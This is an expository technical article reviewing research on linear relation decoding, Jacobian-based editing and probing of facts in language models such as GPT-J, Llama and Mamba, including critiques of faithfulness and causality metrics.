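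### The same pattern in other models

Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL and on Meta's LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion parameters, and ranked the relations by faithfulness in each model. The rank correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. The same relations therefore tend to be easy or hard to reproduce in all three models, even though the models differ greatly in how many facts they recall correctly. LLaMA-13B gets about 614 of the mothers right, and GPT-2 XL only about 84.

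These models are all transformers, so the pattern could come from attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) tested Mamba, a recurrent network without attention. Mamba reads the text in order and carries information forward in a running state, whereas a transformer looks back at earlier tokens. It also has no separate MLPs. Its layers combine a short convolution, the update of the running state, and a gate that controls how much passes through.

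The three authors, two of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, kept its method. They took the 26 factual relations, computed Jacobians at five examples of each, and searched for the best layer, scaling factor and rank in Mamba-2.8b, the largest Mamba model available, and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size. Faithfulness exceeded 50% for 10 of the 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. The count for GPT-J is 13, although its maps used eight examples. In both smaller models, the maps did badly on relations with large ranges.

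Attention is therefore not necessary for linear relations or for this pattern of failures. Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that the cause is the task of predicting text from left to right, since the end of a name is the earliest point where a model can recognise the subject. But all five models were tested with the same prompts and scoring rule, so the results could also be similar because the dataset makes some relations look harder than they are.

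### Do large ranges defeat a linear map?

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations the maps reproduce worst have the names of people or companies as objects. They suggest that these sets of names may be too large for a model to encode linearly at a single layer, so that it needs a more complicated procedure, perhaps over several layers. The paper's web page, *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer LMs*, says more simply that the model cannot encode such a large set in a single state.

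The table above already contains exceptions. The past tense has 76 objects and scores 0.95, while product to company has 30 and scores 0.31. To see whether these are isolated cases, we can group all 46 GPT-J scores by range and average them:

| Range | Relations | Average faithfulness | Average without linguistic relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 14 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 11 to 50 | 19 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
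| 51 to 100 | 9 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Over 100 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Without the linguistic relations, faithfulness falls steadily as the range grows, so the reported pattern is real. Word forms are an exception because "bigger" means almost the same thing as "big". A map can keep most of the subject state and add whatever makes a word comparative, and this works for any number of adjectives. Apple and the name of its CEO, Tim Cook, are not similar in this way.

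So an affine map can produce many different answers, but only if the model's early layers have put the answer into the subject state in a form that is consistent across subjects. The number of objects matters only if it prevents this, and there is some evidence that it needn't. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on made-up facts that paired 4,096 subjects with 4,096 objects at random. With vectors of only 128 dimensions, the models memorised up to 16 such relations perfectly, and a separate linear map for each relation could read the right object from the subject's embedding almost every time. GPT-J has 4,096 dimensions, and the relation with the most objects has only 968. The comparison isn't exact, because the small models were trained on these facts alone until they had learned them all, while GPT-J's training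 data may have mentioned a particular chief executive only a few times.

It's also hard to separate the size of a range from the kind of object in it, because only four relations have more than 100 objects, and in three of them the objects are people. The product-to-company relation has a small range of company names, which counts against size as the explanation and agrees with the original observation. The kind of object can't be the whole explanation either, because headquarters are cities, like capitals, and score 0.21.

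Relations may also be easier to reproduce when many subjects share an object. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.355 between faithfulness and the average number of subjects per object, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.064). Among relations in which every subject has its own object, capitals, largest cities and the bands of lead singers score between 0.86 and 0.92, while parents and chief executives score 0.05 to 0.07. The three high-scoring relations each have fewer than ten test subjects.

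### What eight examples can show

Hernandez and colleagues write that no method they tried exceeded 6% for chief executives, at any layer or with any choice of examples. One of those methods, the eight-example regression, could hardly have succeeded with a range this large, so its failure adds little independent evidence that no linear map exists.

In its standard form, a regression can only predict mixtures of the output states in its data. Eight examples contain at most eight of the 287 chief executives, under 3% of the range. The regression could predict a ninth only if some mixture of those eight output states made the decoder head score that person above all eight, and there's no reason to expect such a mixture. The regression would therefore fail even if the subject states encoded every chief executive in perfectly linear form. The sports relation is a much fairer test, since eight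 athletes can easily cover all five sports.

The Jacobian map doesn't have this limitation, so it can name capitals that weren't among its examples. Its failure on chief executives is therefore better evidence than the regression's failure, but it applies to only one way of estimating a map.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained and tested affine probes on a much larger dataset of 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, covering 42 relations. For each relation, they fitted a probe on 80% of the subjects to map a subject state to the direction that the decoder head uses for the object's first token. They tested it on the other 20% and counted how often the right token ranked first in the whole vocabulary. This score compares the probe's output with the true object, so it does not measure faithfulness. At the best layer, the average over relations was between 0.58 and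 0.66 for people in five models, and between 0.47 and 0.59 for companies.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, had compiled these facts, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset built from Wikipedia and Wikidata. They kept only facts for which the first token of the right answer was among the model's top three predictions. The probes were right for 53% to 55% of subjects in three models, while always giving the most common answer would have been right for 14% to 18%. Results still varied a lot by relation. In two Llama models, the probes were right about the language a person speaks about 85% of the time, but right about place of birth only 30% and 35% of the time.

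Getting a third of birthplaces right is far from perfect, but well above what we'd expect if large ranges ruled out linear encoding. The hardest cases remain open because the final set of relations leaves out people's parents, which were on the original list of attributes, and includes companies' founders but not their chief executives. Some of the probes' success may come from shortcuts in their training data, such as which surnames are common in which cities, and a larger training set gives them more opportunity to learn these.

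### The rise and fall across layers

For most relations, faithfulness rises through the early layers, as we'd expect if the early MLPs are adding attributes to the subject, and drops later. The map for an athlete's sport, for example, stops working after layer 17 of GPT-J. The map for a company's chief executive has low faithfulness at every layer.

Hernandez and colleagues call the drop a "mode switch", in which the model "decisively erases" information about Messi to make room for predicting the next word, "plays". Their evidence is that faithfulness keeps rising in the later layers when the prompt is shortened so that the sport comes directly after "Lionel Messi".

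This experiment is weaker than it looks, because the architecture fixes the result at the last layer for both kinds of prompt. The shortened prompt ends with the subject's last token, so at the final layer the subject state is the output state, and $F(s) = s$. The Jacobian is then the identity matrix, $b_r$ is zero, and the map returns $\beta s$. The decoder head normalises its input, so $\beta$ makes no difference. The map therefore agrees with the model for every subject, giving a faithfulness of 1 regardless of what the model has learned.

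In the full prompt, the output state is at a later token, "of". After the final layer there is no more attention to carry anything from "Messi" to "of", so the subject state has no effect on the output:

$$J = 0, \qquad \text{LRE}(s) = b_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i F(s_i)$$

The map gives the same answer for every athlete, so its faithfulness must fall to that of a constant guess. We can learn about the model only from at what depth faithfulness falls and how suddenly.

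A simpler explanation for a drop at layer 17 is that later tokens have finished reading from the subject by then. The Jacobian measures how much the output depends on the subject state from that layer onwards. If attention has already copied the sport to the end of the prompt, the derivative is small even if the subject state still contains the sport. Hernandez and colleagues' editing experiments are consistent with this. Replacing a subject state with another subject's complete state stopped changing the model's answer at about the same depth where edits based on the map stopped working. They attribute this to information about the original subject that had already escaped from earlier layers.

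The change is even sharper in Mamba. Sen Sharma and colleagues ran prompts about one subject, such as Pelé, and inserted single hidden states from a run about another, such as Michael Jordan. Across 400 facts, states at the subject's last token could restore the other subject's answer up to about layer 46. In later layers, almost all of the effect came from states at the end of the prompt. Blocking the subject's tokens from passing information forward around layers 43 to 48 lowered the probability of the right answer.

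If the model erased the facts, a trained probe should fail in the late layers too, because its accuracy depends on whether the information is in the state, not on whether the rest of the network uses it. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes mostly don't fail there. Their accuracy rises through the middle layers, levels off, and dips only slightly at the end. On T-REx, it peaked about 75% of the way through all three models. None of these models is GPT-J, and the T-REx probes used an average over all the subject's tokens, so the results can't rule out erasure in the original experiment, though they make it unlikely as a general rule.

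A milder version of the idea may still be right, in which predicting the next word partly obscures a fact without removing it. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on sentences about their 4,610 subjects. A linear probe found the right answer for 71% of held-out subjects before the layer and 52% after it. Much like Hernandez and colleagues, they attribute the drop to the state at the subject also being used to predict the next word.

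### What first-token scoring counts as a match

All the 2023 scores depend on the first token of the object. If two objects start with the same token, a map can confuse them and still get full credit. Hernandez and colleagues counted how often this could happen. In 26 relations every object has its own first token, and on average over all relations the number of distinct first tokens is 93% of the number of objects. The average leaves out how concentrated the problem is:

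| Relation | Distinct objects | Distinct first tokens in GPT-J | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to mother | 962 | 380 | 0.14 |
| Person to father | 968 | 400 | 0.07 |
| Person to university | 69 | 37 | 0.64 |
| President to year of birth | 15 | 9 | 0.54 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 208 | 0.06 |
| President to year of election | 18 | 14 | 0.52 |

The score for the university relation is the most affected. Rohweder and colleagues recounted it in 2026 and found that 29 of the 69 universities begin with the word "University". Their model, OLMo 3, gives that token as its answer for 54 of the 91 people in the dataset. A map that returned "University" for everyone, without using the subject state, would therefore agree with the model 59% of the time, which matches the faithfulness of 0.59 they measured for this relation. The map may not do this, but its score is no evidence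 that it recovers where anyone studied. GPT-J's score of 0.64 is open to the same objection, although they didn't recount it for that model.

Years cause a different problem. LLaMA-13B's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits numbers into single digits, so every presidential birth year in the dataset has the first token "1", and every election year has "1" or "2". Hernandez and colleagues excluded both relations for that model. OLMo 3's tokeniser splits " 1743" into a space, "174" and "3", so the model and the map both predicted a space, and both relations initially scored 1.000. Rohweder and colleagues noticed this and moved the space into the prompt, which reduced the scores to 0.74 and 0.79. Even these scores mostly test whether the map finds the right decade, because the first token now contains only the first three digits of the year. In GPT-J, several of the years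 also share a first token, so its scores of 0.54 and 0.52 may be too high.

Collisions can't explain the failures for parents and chief executives, because a map that gets the first token wrong would also get the full name wrong. Stricter scoring could only lower these results. The filter is more doubtful, since it counts the fact as known if GPT-J predicts "John" for someone whose listed father is John Smith. Some of the 206 fathers may therefore be common first names that happened to fit. The same name can't have fit too many of them, though, or a map that always returned it would have scored well above 0.07.

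Repeated answers can also inflate a score, even when no two objects share a token. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), which used first-token faithfulness on 28 relations in four models, warns about this. If a model keeps giving one default answer for a relation and the map gives it too, their agreement looks like a successful readout. This is most likely when a relation has few possible answers. For example, the score of 0.56 for matching 798 landmarks to five continents is hard to interpret without knowing how often GPT-J gives its most common answer.

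The rule can also be too strict. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo 3's "Sao Paulo" counts as wrong because, without the accent, its first token differs from that of "São Paulo" in the data. "Delhi" also counts as wrong because the data lists India's capital as "New Delhi". Yet a bare "N" counts as Ngerulmud, the capital of Palau. They recommend scoring the complete object. The model can write out a full name one token at a time, but the map produces only a single output state.

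Most of the main results hold despite these problems. With the university relation dropped, 21 of GPT-J's 46 relations score above 0.60, but only six of the 26 factual ones do. Capitals, sports and past tenses have no collisions, so their high scores don't depend on shared first tokens. The low scores for headquarters and for the companies that make products don't depend on them either.

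## Changing an answer by inverting the map, 2023 to 2024

A map can give the same answers as a model without using the same information. Suppose most of the trumpeters in a test set play jazz, and the hidden state at each name encodes both genre and instrument. A map that used genre would output "trumpet" for most of the trumpeters and score well, even if the model did not use genre to complete the sentence.

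The Jacobian map is less prone to this problem than a trained probe, but its derivatives describe how the model responds to tiny changes, and they may not predict the effect of a larger one, such as replacing one musician's instrument with another's. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted the map to calculate how the subject state would have to change to produce a chosen answer, then made that change inside the model.

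### From trumpet to guitar

The edit needs two subjects of the same relation. Miles Davis has the subject state $s$ and the output state $o$, which gives "trumpet". Cat Stevens has $s'$ and $o'$, which gives "guitar". If one affine map describes both, then

$$o = \beta W_r s + b_r, \qquad o' = \beta W_r s' + b_r$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $b_r$, and multiplying by the inverse of the matrix gives the difference between the subjects:

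$$s' - s = \frac{1}{\beta}\, W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

Hernandez and colleagues found that edits had to be larger than this to work well, so they multiplied them by $\beta$, the factor that corrects the map's slope. That leaves

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

They run "Miles Davis plays the" and "Cat Stevens plays the" through GPT-J and record the two output states. They subtract one from the other and multiply the difference by the inverse to get $\Delta s$. Then they run the Davis prompt again, add $\Delta s$ to the hidden state at "Davis" after layer 9, and let the remaining layers run as usual. The model continues with "guitar live with his band" instead of "trumpet in his band".

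The causality score is the share of such edits after which the new object's first token is the model's top prediction out of the whole vocabulary. The edit uses neither $b_r$ nor the scaling factor $\beta$, so the score tests only the matrix, and the average score in GPT-J is the same whatever $\beta$ the readout uses.

### Why the full inverse fails

Inverting a matrix turns its weakest effects into its strongest. Take a matrix with only two inputs and two outputs:

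$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad o' - o = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The full inverse divides the first wanted change by 2 and the second by 0.01, so it moves $s$ by (0.5, 10). Almost all of this move goes towards making the smaller of the two changes. If the 0.01 is mostly estimation noise, the move is useless. It may also take $s$ so far from any real musician's state that the linear approximation no longer holds.

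A rank-one inverse keeps only the stronger effect and moves $s$ by (0.5, 0). The output then changes by (1, 0), which lacks the 0.1 in the second coordinate but is most of the intended change, and the move is one-twentieth as long.

GPT-J's matrices are not diagonal, but every matrix has a singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^T$, which expresses it as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors in $\Sigma$ are the singular values. A pseudoinverse of rank $k$ inverts the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero:

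$$W^\dagger = V_k \Sigma_k^{-1} U_k^T$$

For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues searched for the rank that gave the best causality score. The chosen ranks run from 17, for the gender of a first name, to 243, for antonyms, out of a possible 4,096. Causality improves until the rank reaches about 256 and then falls, while faithfulness levels off. We would expect this from the small example, because a singular value of 0.01 adds almost nothing when the map multiplies by it but a great deal when the edit divides by it.

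### How often the edits work

Over 46 relations in GPT-J, the mean causality score is 0.81 and the mean faithfulness score is 0.59. Causality is higher than faithfulness in 44 of the relations, and the edits succeed at least half the time in 40.

| Relation | Layer | Rank | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 3 | 68 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adjective to comparative | 10 | 121 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
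| City to country | 2 | 115 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Musician to instrument | 9 | 198 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Task to tool | 5 | 145 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Company to chief executive | 6 | 173 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Star to constellation | 8 | 152 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Relations with high faithfulness also tend to have high causality. The correlation is 0.84 with the layer and rank that give the best causality, and 0.74 with those that give the best faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that a map that influences the model's predictions is also faithful to the model. But they also chose $\beta$ to make the two scores agree, which partly explains the 0.84. At $\beta = 1$ the correlation is 0.58.

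Replacing one hidden state may not change an answer even if the replacement is perfect, so causality scores should be compared with a ceiling. Hernandez and colleagues measured this ceiling by inserting Cat Stevens's actual subject state in place of Davis's. On the relations they examined layer by layer, their edits worked about as often as the real state did, and both success rates peaked and dipped at the same layers.

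They also tried inserting either the output state $o'$ or the decoder head's row for "guitar" directly at the subject's position. Neither reproduced the pattern. If either had, the original edit might have worked only by giving later layers the word "guitar" to copy.

### Why an edit can succeed where the readout fails

For cities and countries, the map gives the model's answer for fewer than half the subjects, yet 89% of edits succeed. One reason is that the edit starts from an output state that already encodes the new country, and the rest of the network then processes the edited state, applying all the nonlinear steps that the map leaves out. The readout uses only the city's hidden state.

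The underestimated slope also does less harm to an edit. In the earlier $\tanh$ example, the unscaled map predicts 0.42 at $x = 1$, where the true value is 0.76. To change the output from −0.76 at $x = -1$ to 0.76, an edit divides the difference of 1.52 by the slope of 0.42 and moves $x$ by 3.6, to 2.6. This is well past $x = 1$, but the curve is so flat there that the output is only 0.99. Such an overshoot may be harmless when only the top-ranked token matters.

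The choice of layer also favours edits. For cities, edits worked best at layer 2, where the country may still be hard to read from the state. An edit can work before the state contains the country, because every later layer processes the changed state. The 0.44 is therefore weak evidence of how well a map could read the country from a later layer.

Stars and their constellations show the opposite pattern, with a faithfulness of 0.41 and a causality score of 0.27. GPT-J gets about 276 of these facts right, so a small sample doesn't explain the result. Perhaps the model takes part of the answer from other tokens in the star's name, which the edit doesn't change. Results from OLMo 3 hint at this. Rohweder and colleagues had it write freely about 361 stars, and it mentioned the right constellation for 48% of them. A general readout of the star's hidden state, fitted without reference to constellations,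 placed the right one among its top five tokens for only 6%. For landmarks and their countries, the figures were 56% and 30%. But this is a different model and a different readout, and the constellation could be present at the last token in a form that the readout misses.

Even a correct edit can fail because of leakage, which happens when later tokens pick up information about the original subject from layers before the edit. By layer 9, "plays" and "the" may already have picked up the trumpet from "Davis", and deeper edits leave more time for this to happen. Hernandez and colleagues found that causality drops at earlier layers than faithfulness does, which they attribute partly to leakage. Leakage would also help explain why the correlation falls to 0.74 when the layer is chosen for faithfulness. A low causality score at a deep layer is therefore weak evidence against the map.

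### What a successful edit proves

A successful edit shows that changing the subject state in the calculated direction can change the answer. Faithfulness alone cannot show this causal effect. The result is less surprising because, for a very small change at one of the eight example subjects, that subject's own Jacobian would predict the effect almost exactly. The edits test whether the average of the eight Jacobians still works for a different subject and a much larger change, and for most relations it does.

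The target $o'$ comes from a real subject, so the experimenters know that the model can produce it. But $o'$ is the entire output state for Cat Stevens, which may contain more than the word "guitar". Taking the target from a real subject also means that the edit doesn't require computing what anyone plays. For chief executives, an edit makes the model name a chosen person 31% of the time, which is impressive when there are 287 to choose from. This doesn't show that a company's hidden state encodes its chief executive linearly, because the edit needs only some change to that state that leads to the right name.

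Hernandez and colleagues describe no separate set of subjects for choosing the layer and rank, so the search over these settings probably inflates the scores somewhat, especially for small relations such as the one with 18 cities.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) raises a more basic objection. It examines edits that change a hidden state along only a few directions. Such an edit can activate a "dormant parallel pathway", a route to the output that the model doesn't normally use, and so make the model behave as if a fact had changed. Suppose that moving a musician's hidden state along some direction would strongly affect the predicted instrument, but that all musicians have nearly the same value along it. The model can't be using that direction to tell trumpeters from guitarists, yet an edit could still push a trumpeter's state along it and make the model predict "guitar".

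The inverted Jacobian is open to this objection because it depends on how sensitive the output is to each direction, regardless of whether real subjects differ along it. Matching the success rate of Cat Stevens's real state doesn't answer the objection, since two different changes can produce the same word.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own edits against the same objection. It argues that the 2023 paper recommends editing the residual stream, the running sum that makes up the hidden states here, to avoid the illusion. Hernandez and colleagues edit the residual stream too. The 2025 paper also argues that its method looks for nearly independent parts of the state, but this argument doesn't apply to edits made by inverting a Jacobian.

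Faithfulness is a better defence against the dormant-pathway objection, because a map can give different answers for Davis and Stevens only if their unedited states differ along directions that affect its output. When faithfulness and the edits' success rate are both high, as for capitals, a dormant pathway is therefore an unlikely explanation. It is much harder to rule out for chief executives, where the edits work five times as often as the readout.

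The causality score also doesn't measure side effects. An edit counts as a success if the model now says Davis plays the guitar, even if it also now gets his birthplace wrong. Hernandez and colleagues checked only that some longer continuations remained fluent. For example, after they changed Siri's creator from Apple to Google, the model wrote that Siri "has become a huge success within Google Maps".

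Ravfogel and colleagues measured side effects in their one-layer transformers trained on random facts. They fitted a linear readout for each relation, used its truncated pseudoinverse to change one answer, and checked whether the subject's answers for other relations changed. In models with enough dimensions to memorise the facts, the edits generally changed the chosen answer and left the others unchanged. The full pseudoinverse added noise here too. They caution that their evidence for this mechanism in pretrained language models is only correlational.

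### One direction for each object

Hernandez and colleagues computed a new edit for every pair of subjects. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted the map to find a single direction for each object of a relation, such as "located in France". The same direction can be used to detect or change the property in any city's hidden state.

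They take every training subject with the object $o$, map its output state back through the pseudoinverse, and average:

$$\tilde v_o = \text{mean}\left[W^\dagger(o - b)\right], \qquad v_o = \frac{\tilde v_o}{\lVert \tilde v_o \rVert}$$

The second step gives every direction a length of one, so the scaling factor has no effect. For a new subject, the classifier picks the object whose direction has the largest dot product with the subject state. This is easier than the faithfulness task because the classifier chooses only among the relation's known objects.

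They also fit the map differently. Its output is an average over all the object's tokens, which distinguishes "Bill Gates" from "Bill Clinton", and it comes from a layer before the last. In Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the map runs from layer 17 to layer 21. They used 20 examples per map and an inverse of rank 192.

To change "Paris is located in the country of" from France to Germany, they subtract the France direction and add the Germany one:

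$$\Delta s^{(l)} = \alpha\,\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert\,(v_{\text{Germany}} - v_{\text{France}})$$

where $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at the subject's last token after layer $l$, and $\alpha$ is 0.075 for Llama 2 and 0.05 for GPT-J. They do this at every layer to prevent leakage, although the other tokens of a longer name remain unedited.

The comparison used 39 of the 47 relations. It left out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because only one country has Paris as its capital, which leaves no second country to test on. One alternative method was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The other averaged the hidden states of the subjects that share an object.

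| Method | Llama 2 accuracy | Llama 2 causality | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Inverted map, first token and final layer | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Averaged hidden states | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These causality scores are not comparable with the 0.81 that Hernandez and colleagues reported, because an edit counts as successful here if the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if a third word is more probable than both.

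The advantage in changing answers was statistically significant in both models on all five random splits. The advantage in classification held on all five splits for Llama 2 but not for GPT-J, where the inverted map did significantly better on one split and the SVM on another. These tests give every subject equal weight, whereas the table gives every relation equal weight, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.75 for GPT-J depends partly on counting small relations as much as large ones.

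The inverted map is probably better at changing answers because an SVM can use any feature that separates French cities from the rest, including features that the model doesn't use when it names the country. In the second row of the table, the version closest to the original map changes answers just as well, so the new fitting method improved only classification.

Chanin and colleagues could not explain one of their results. When they fitted the map for "located in France" on a single French city, accuracy across the dataset was 0.31. When they used a single city from another country, it was 0.69. Their formula suggests a partial answer. With one example $s_1$ whose output state is $o_1$, the added vector is $b = o_1 - Ws_1$, so

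$$W^\dagger(o - b) = W^\dagger(o - o_1) + W^\dagger W s_1$$

If the example is also the only French city in the training data, then $o = o_1$ and the first term vanishes. This leaves only part of that city's own hidden state, which contains no information about how France differs from other countries. If the example is a German city, the first term remains and gives that difference.

Chanin and colleagues assume that when a model answers correctly, the subject's hidden state contains the fact, but they point out that this can be false. GPT-J correctly names Clint Eastwood as the father of Sam Eastwood, but it also names him as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. So a direction for "father: Clint Eastwood" may detect little more than the surname. Their method will also fail for facts that attention adds at later tokens, because it uses only the subject's hidden state.

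## Reading an attribute from a hidden state, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can also use a fitted map to inspect a model. Hernandez and colleagues call this use the attribute lens. To measure faithfulness, they apply each map to prompts about its relation, but the sport map accepts any vector with 4,096 coordinates, so an experimenter can give it a hidden state from any text, at any token and layer, and see which sport it returns.

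### Two attributes from the same states

Their example is the unfinished sentence "Bill Bradley was a". Bradley is a former US senator who was once a basketball player and studied at Princeton.

1. Run GPT-J on the sentence and record the hidden state $h$ of every token after every layer.
2. Choose a relation with a fitted map, such as "plays the sport of".
3. For each hidden state, compute $D(\beta W_r h + b_r)$, where $D$ is the decoder head, and turn the scores into probabilities.
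4. Write the most probable token in a grid with one cell for each token and layer, and shade the cell by its probability.

The sport map assigns high probability to "basketball" when applied to the hidden states at Bradley's name. The university map gives "Princeton" from the same hidden states. The sentence mentions neither sport nor education, so GPT-J must have learned both facts in training.

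The logit lens gives one list of tokens for each hidden state, whereas the attribute lens gives a different list for each relation. A trained classifier is also specific to one attribute, but it can output only the classes in its training data. If those are five sports, it will assign one of the five to a violinist. The attribute lens can return any of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

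In practice it has less freedom than that. The anchor is the same for every input, so a map fitted on athletes may well return a sport for a violinist too. "Basketball" is therefore informative only if the lens gives other sports for other people. "Princeton" is better evidence, because the dataset contains 69 universities and, unlike many of the others, this one doesn't begin with "University". Wrong answers in the grid are also hard to interpret, because the map comes from the last token of the subject after one chosen layer, and most of the cells are for other tokens or layers.

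### Baiting GPT-J into a falsehood

Hernandez and colleagues suggest using the lens to find outputs that contradict a model's own internal knowledge. To test this, they wrote prompts that bait GPT-J into a false answer. A repetition prompt states twice that the capital city of England is Oslo, then begins the sentence a third time. An instruction prompt states the falsehood once and then tells the model to repeat it exactly. They used 11,891 prompts of each kind, all based on facts that GPT-J completes correctly without the bait. They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, "England", and recorded how highly the true object ranked:

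| Prompt | Readout | True object first | In top two | In top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Repetition | Attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction | Attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The top-three scores are a fairer baseline for the lens than the 2% and 3%, which only show that the bait worked. In 41% of the repetition prompts, the true object is among GPT-J's own three most likely tokens, and in 31% it ranks second. The lens's top-three score is 30 points higher than GPT-J's for repetition prompts and 53 points higher for instruction prompts.

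The result supports the claim that a false statement in the text usually leaves the true fact readable at the subject. It could have been different, because the last "England" comes after "Oslo", and attention could have carried the false answer into its hidden state. But GPT-J can state all of these facts when the prompt contains no distracting text, so the experiment doesn't show that the lens can find facts the model never states.

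Many of the lens's misses may not be caused by the distraction. Without distraction, the maps reproduce 59% of GPT-J's answers on average, which is close to the 54% and 63% with it. The comparison is rough, because that average gives every relation equal weight, while large relations probably dominate the distraction prompts. GPT-J gets only about 5,500 of the dataset's facts right, so the prompts must also use many facts more than once.

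Detecting falsehoods this way also requires knowing how often the lens conflicts with a correct answer. The experiment can't measure this, because GPT-J almost never answers correctly in it. The faithfulness scores suggest that the rate varies widely by relation. The map's answer differs from GPT-J's 12% of the time when GPT-J correctly names a capital, and 94% of the time when it correctly names a chief executive. A conflict between lens and output is therefore worth investigating only for relations with a faithful map.

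### What a probe, a map and an edit each test

The statement that a hidden state "linearly encodes" a fact can mean three different things, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| A trained probe can recover the fact from the state | Accuracy on subjects outside the training data, compared with controls |
| The model's own step from the state to the answer is close to affine | Faithfulness of a map derived from that step, on new subjects |
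| The model uses the information in the state to answer | Changing the state and seeing whether the answer changes as expected |

One of these can be true without the others. The final-layer state at Messi's name has no effect on how the model completes the sentence, but a probe might still read his sport from it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which models learned a task from data where some linguistic property never varied. Probes could still predict the property from the models' representations, even though it was useless for the task. In the distraction experiment, the lens often recovers "London" at "England" while GPT-J answers "Oslo", so a readable fact need not determine the output. Edits to a company's state can change the chief executive that GPT-J names, even though the affine readout almost always fails for this relation.

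A failed map also doesn't show that the fact is missing or that the model stores it nonlinearly. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state, $x$, is 1 for every trumpeter and −1 for every guitarist, and that the model computes its answer as

$$F(x) = \tanh(10x)$$

The storage is perfectly linear, and a probe would classify all the musicians correctly. But the slope of $F$ is below one ten-millionth at both points, so the Jacobian map returns roughly zero for every musician, and no reasonable value of $\beta$ would correct this.

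Now suppose the state has two coordinates, each 1 or −1, and musicians play the trumpet if the two are equal and the guitar if they differ. The model computes $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, which is 1 for trumpeters and −1 for guitarists. This storage is nonlinear, because no straight line separates the two groups. The derivatives are $(x_2, x_1)$, which average to zero over the four combinations, so the Jacobian map again returns zero for everyone. Since the map's output is the same in both examples, only a test on the hidden states themselves could distinguish them.

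One way to test whether restricting a probe to be linear distorts the results is to compare it with a small neural network trained on the same states. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes this comparison for models trained on abstract tasks such as tracking nested brackets. The small network did slightly better than the linear probe in some models (0.969 against 0.961 in one transformer) and generally worse in others, so the restriction had not distorted the results. A large gain for the network would have been harder to interpret, because a probe that can compute more can also learn more of the task by itself.

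### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. A probe can learn the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

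| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is no better than the linear probe on real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a lot, getting 71.2% of the random tags right. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but their selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both tasks.

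Later work questioned whether random tags are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, which makes the control unlike natural language and ideal for a probe that only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a readout based on prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. One explanation is that a random tag depends only on the word. If the model's representation identifies the word, it already contains most of what the control task requires, so the score doesn't come entirely from what the probe learned.

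Factual probes need a different control from Hewitt and Liang's. In their experiment, most words in the test data also occur in the training data, so memorising them helps, whereas a probe for capitals is tested on countries it has never seen. If we gave every country a random capital, the training countries would carry no information about the test countries, and the control would score at chance however well the probe memorised. With labels shuffled between sequences, the control probes in *Refit the Probe* also scored near chance, between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task where guessing gives 0.5.

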